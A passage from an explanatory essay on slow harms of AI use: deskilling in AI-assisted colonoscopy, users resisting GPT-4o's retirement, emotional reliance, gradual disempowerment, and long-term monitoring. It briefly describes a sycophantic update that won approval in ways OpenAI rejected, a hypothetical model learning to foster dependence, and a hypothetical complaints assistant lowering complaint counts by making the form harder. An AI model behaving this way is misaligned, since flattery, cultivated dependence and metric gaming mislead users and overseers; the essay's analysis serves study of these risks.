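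A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with a similar tool, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimeters. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the tool and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjustment.

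Pedersen and colleagues think the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The tool might make doctors less attentive while they expect its help, and this effect might wear off once they stop using it. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a real loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors also had well over a year of extra practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss.

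*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish finding as a reason for further research and concludes that nobody has yet established how large such effects are or how long they last. That is a fair reading, though after the Norwegian trial a permanent loss looks less likely than it did in 2025.

### When users want the old model back

Rollback depends on people accepting a system's removal, which chatbot users may resist. Also, if doctors search less carefully while they expect AI to help, a hospital that suddenly switched it off would not immediately return to its old detection rate.

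OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because of demands from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Some users had become attached to the model's warm, people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said that customers had also asked for more time to move creative work to another model.

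GPT-4o, the model they wanted back, was worse by OpenAI's own safety measures. *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies and did better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. The people most attached to a model may therefore have the most to gain from its replacement and also object to it most strongly.

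OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, six months after its first attempt, but kept it available to developers through the API. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, though given ChatGPT's size that could still be several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were protesting again, partly over its replacement's colder personality.

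OpenAI's April rollback had not caused this trouble. The version it withdrew then was less than a week old, whereas by August people had been using GPT-4o itself for many months.

The episode is limited evidence. OpenAI was replacing an old product in August, and it might not have brought the model back if it had withdrawn it as dangerous. Many customers may have preferred GPT-4o without depending on it. The eventual retirement also shows that a company can retire a model by offering a better substitute and waiting, although a developer that discovers a serious fault may not have six months to wait.

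### Perverse behavior and side effects

One can often tell perverse behavior from an ordinary side effect by asking whether the harm would remain if the system did exactly what its designers wanted. The Polish clinics' tool marked growths on a screen, as intended, so if doctors became less attentive as a result, that was a side effect. The sycophantic update was perverse behavior because the model was winning approval in a way that OpenAI rejected once it understood what was happening.

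Emotional reliance on a chatbot may or may not result from perverse behavior. A model trained on users' approval might learn to make people feel that they need it, which would be perverse. But a kind and patient model might attract lonely people without any flaw in its goal. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, automated graders found that the text chatbot reminded people of the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages, which doesn't look like an attempt to isolate them. The heaviest users still had the worst outcomes on average.

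Developers can change a reward that teaches a model to foster dependence. If a model causes harm even though it is behaving well, they may have to limit how long people use it, and a hospital may have to schedule regular time for staff to practice without AI.

Side effects such as dependence also make perverse behavior harder to catch. Suppose the complaints company has used its assistant for three years and no longer employs anyone who remembers how many complaints used to arrive in a normal month. If the assistant then lowers the number of complaints by making the form harder to complete, nobody there will find the low figure suspicious. The company will also have lost the people who could have answered customers while it fixed the fault.

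### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this concern from one company to a whole society. They argue that incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding people's influence over the economy, culture and government, even if no AI system is hostile and no single advance transforms the world.

Their argument starts from the fact that institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some influence even where their formal rights are weak, because they can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each institution has a reason to use it, and one that declines may lose out to a rival that uses it. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. For example, a government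 that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less to fear from an unhappy workforce.

Suppose that every three months, people hand over to AI 5% of the important decisions they still make. After five years, they would be making only 36% of the decisions they began with. At each review, the latest change would look small and the earlier ones would already seem normal.

This is a serious problem for gradual deployment because the process could satisfy most of the safeguard's conditions. Power would grow in small steps, people could watch each one, and no step would produce a failure that anyone had to correct. Careful monitoring of each system might even speed up the process by giving people good reasons to trust that system with more. In this argument, step-by-step adoption leads people to a position they would never have chosen if offered it all at once.

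Kulveit and colleagues want societies to moderate the growth of AI's influence and increase people's influence through regulation, international coordination and new research. Testing models one at a time would not be enough.

Critics have questioned whether the process would run that far. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of this argument and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. But interruptions seem likely. People who lose their jobs could still vote for many years before their votes stopped counting, and they would have strong reasons to demand taxes, public ownership or limits on automation. AI systems that serve individual users well could also warn them about what was happening and help them organize.

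These replies make the worst outcome less likely without removing the problem. Voters can resist a loss of influence only if they notice it while they still have enough influence to act. They may also disagree for years about whether AI is the cause. The argument is a plausible account of incentives, but nobody has observed the whole process, and the argument provides no reliable estimate of how likely the final catastrophe is.

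### Whether slow harms leave time to respond

A slow harm should be easier to survive than a sudden one, because people can study it, argue about it and change course. Supporters of gradual release rely on the same hope when they expect society to adapt. OpenAI's work on emotional reliance offers some support for this. Its researchers began studying the problem in the fall of 2024 and published results in March 2025. By October, about a year after the research began, the company had changed the model and added new tests for later releases.

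Colonoscopy is a less comforting example. The European endoscopy society warned in 2019 that doctors could lose skill from using AI. Budzyń and colleagues found no earlier original research on the question when they published their study in 2025, using data from 2021 and 2022. The Norwegian trial followed in 2026, and its results conflict with theirs. Seven years after the warning, doctors still don't know whether the problem is real, although the tools have been in use for much of that time.

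*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens a society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe. A hospital's staff could lose a little skill each year as they rely on an AI system, without much harm, and then find during a long outage that nobody can manage without it. The years before the outage are useful only if somebody measures the loss of skill as it happens.

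### What long-term monitoring would settle

Developers could build the missing comparison group into a staged release. When a company introduces a feature that might encourage attachment, such as a more expressive voice, it could choose some users at random to receive it a year later. It would survey both groups every few months about their friendships, sleep and work. If the groups stayed alike for a year, the feature probably has little effect on the average person. If differences appeared only after the fourth month, the company would know that trials of similar features lasting four months or less are of little use.

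Delaying a feature for one group would not show the effects of chatbots in general, since both groups would still have one. To measure those effects, researchers could recruit heavy users willing to stop for three months and randomly choose who stops immediately. If those who stopped became less lonely than those who continued, heavy use was part of the cause. If the two groups were equally lonely, the worse outcomes in the OpenAI and MIT trial more likely reflect who chooses to talk to a chatbot for a long time. About 1,000 people might be enough to detect a moderate change in average loneliness, but a study of rare crises would need closer to the 163,000 people per group calculated above.

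Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which doctors work for periods with and without AI in random order. Such a trial could measure unassisted detection the day after a doctor uses the tool, and again after a month without it. If detection dropped at first but recovered within the month, that would support the idea of a temporary lapse in attention, whereas a lasting drop would mean that hospitals need to keep training doctors to work without AI.

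Companies could test their dependence on an AI system by switching it off for a planned week each year. A company that uses AI to handle complaints, for example, would record how long customers waited and how many problems its staff could solve. It should compare each year's results with the first year's as well as the previous year's.

Gradual disempowerment is the hardest of these harms to monitor, because there is no comparable society without AI to measure against. Governments and large companies could still record which important decisions they leave to AI, how often people overrule it, and how long they could operate without it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be much weaker if people kept overruling AI when they had good reason to and institutions could still run without it. If both abilities declined year after year without anyone choosing this, that would be strong evidence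 for the argument, and people might see the trend in these records while they could still reverse it.
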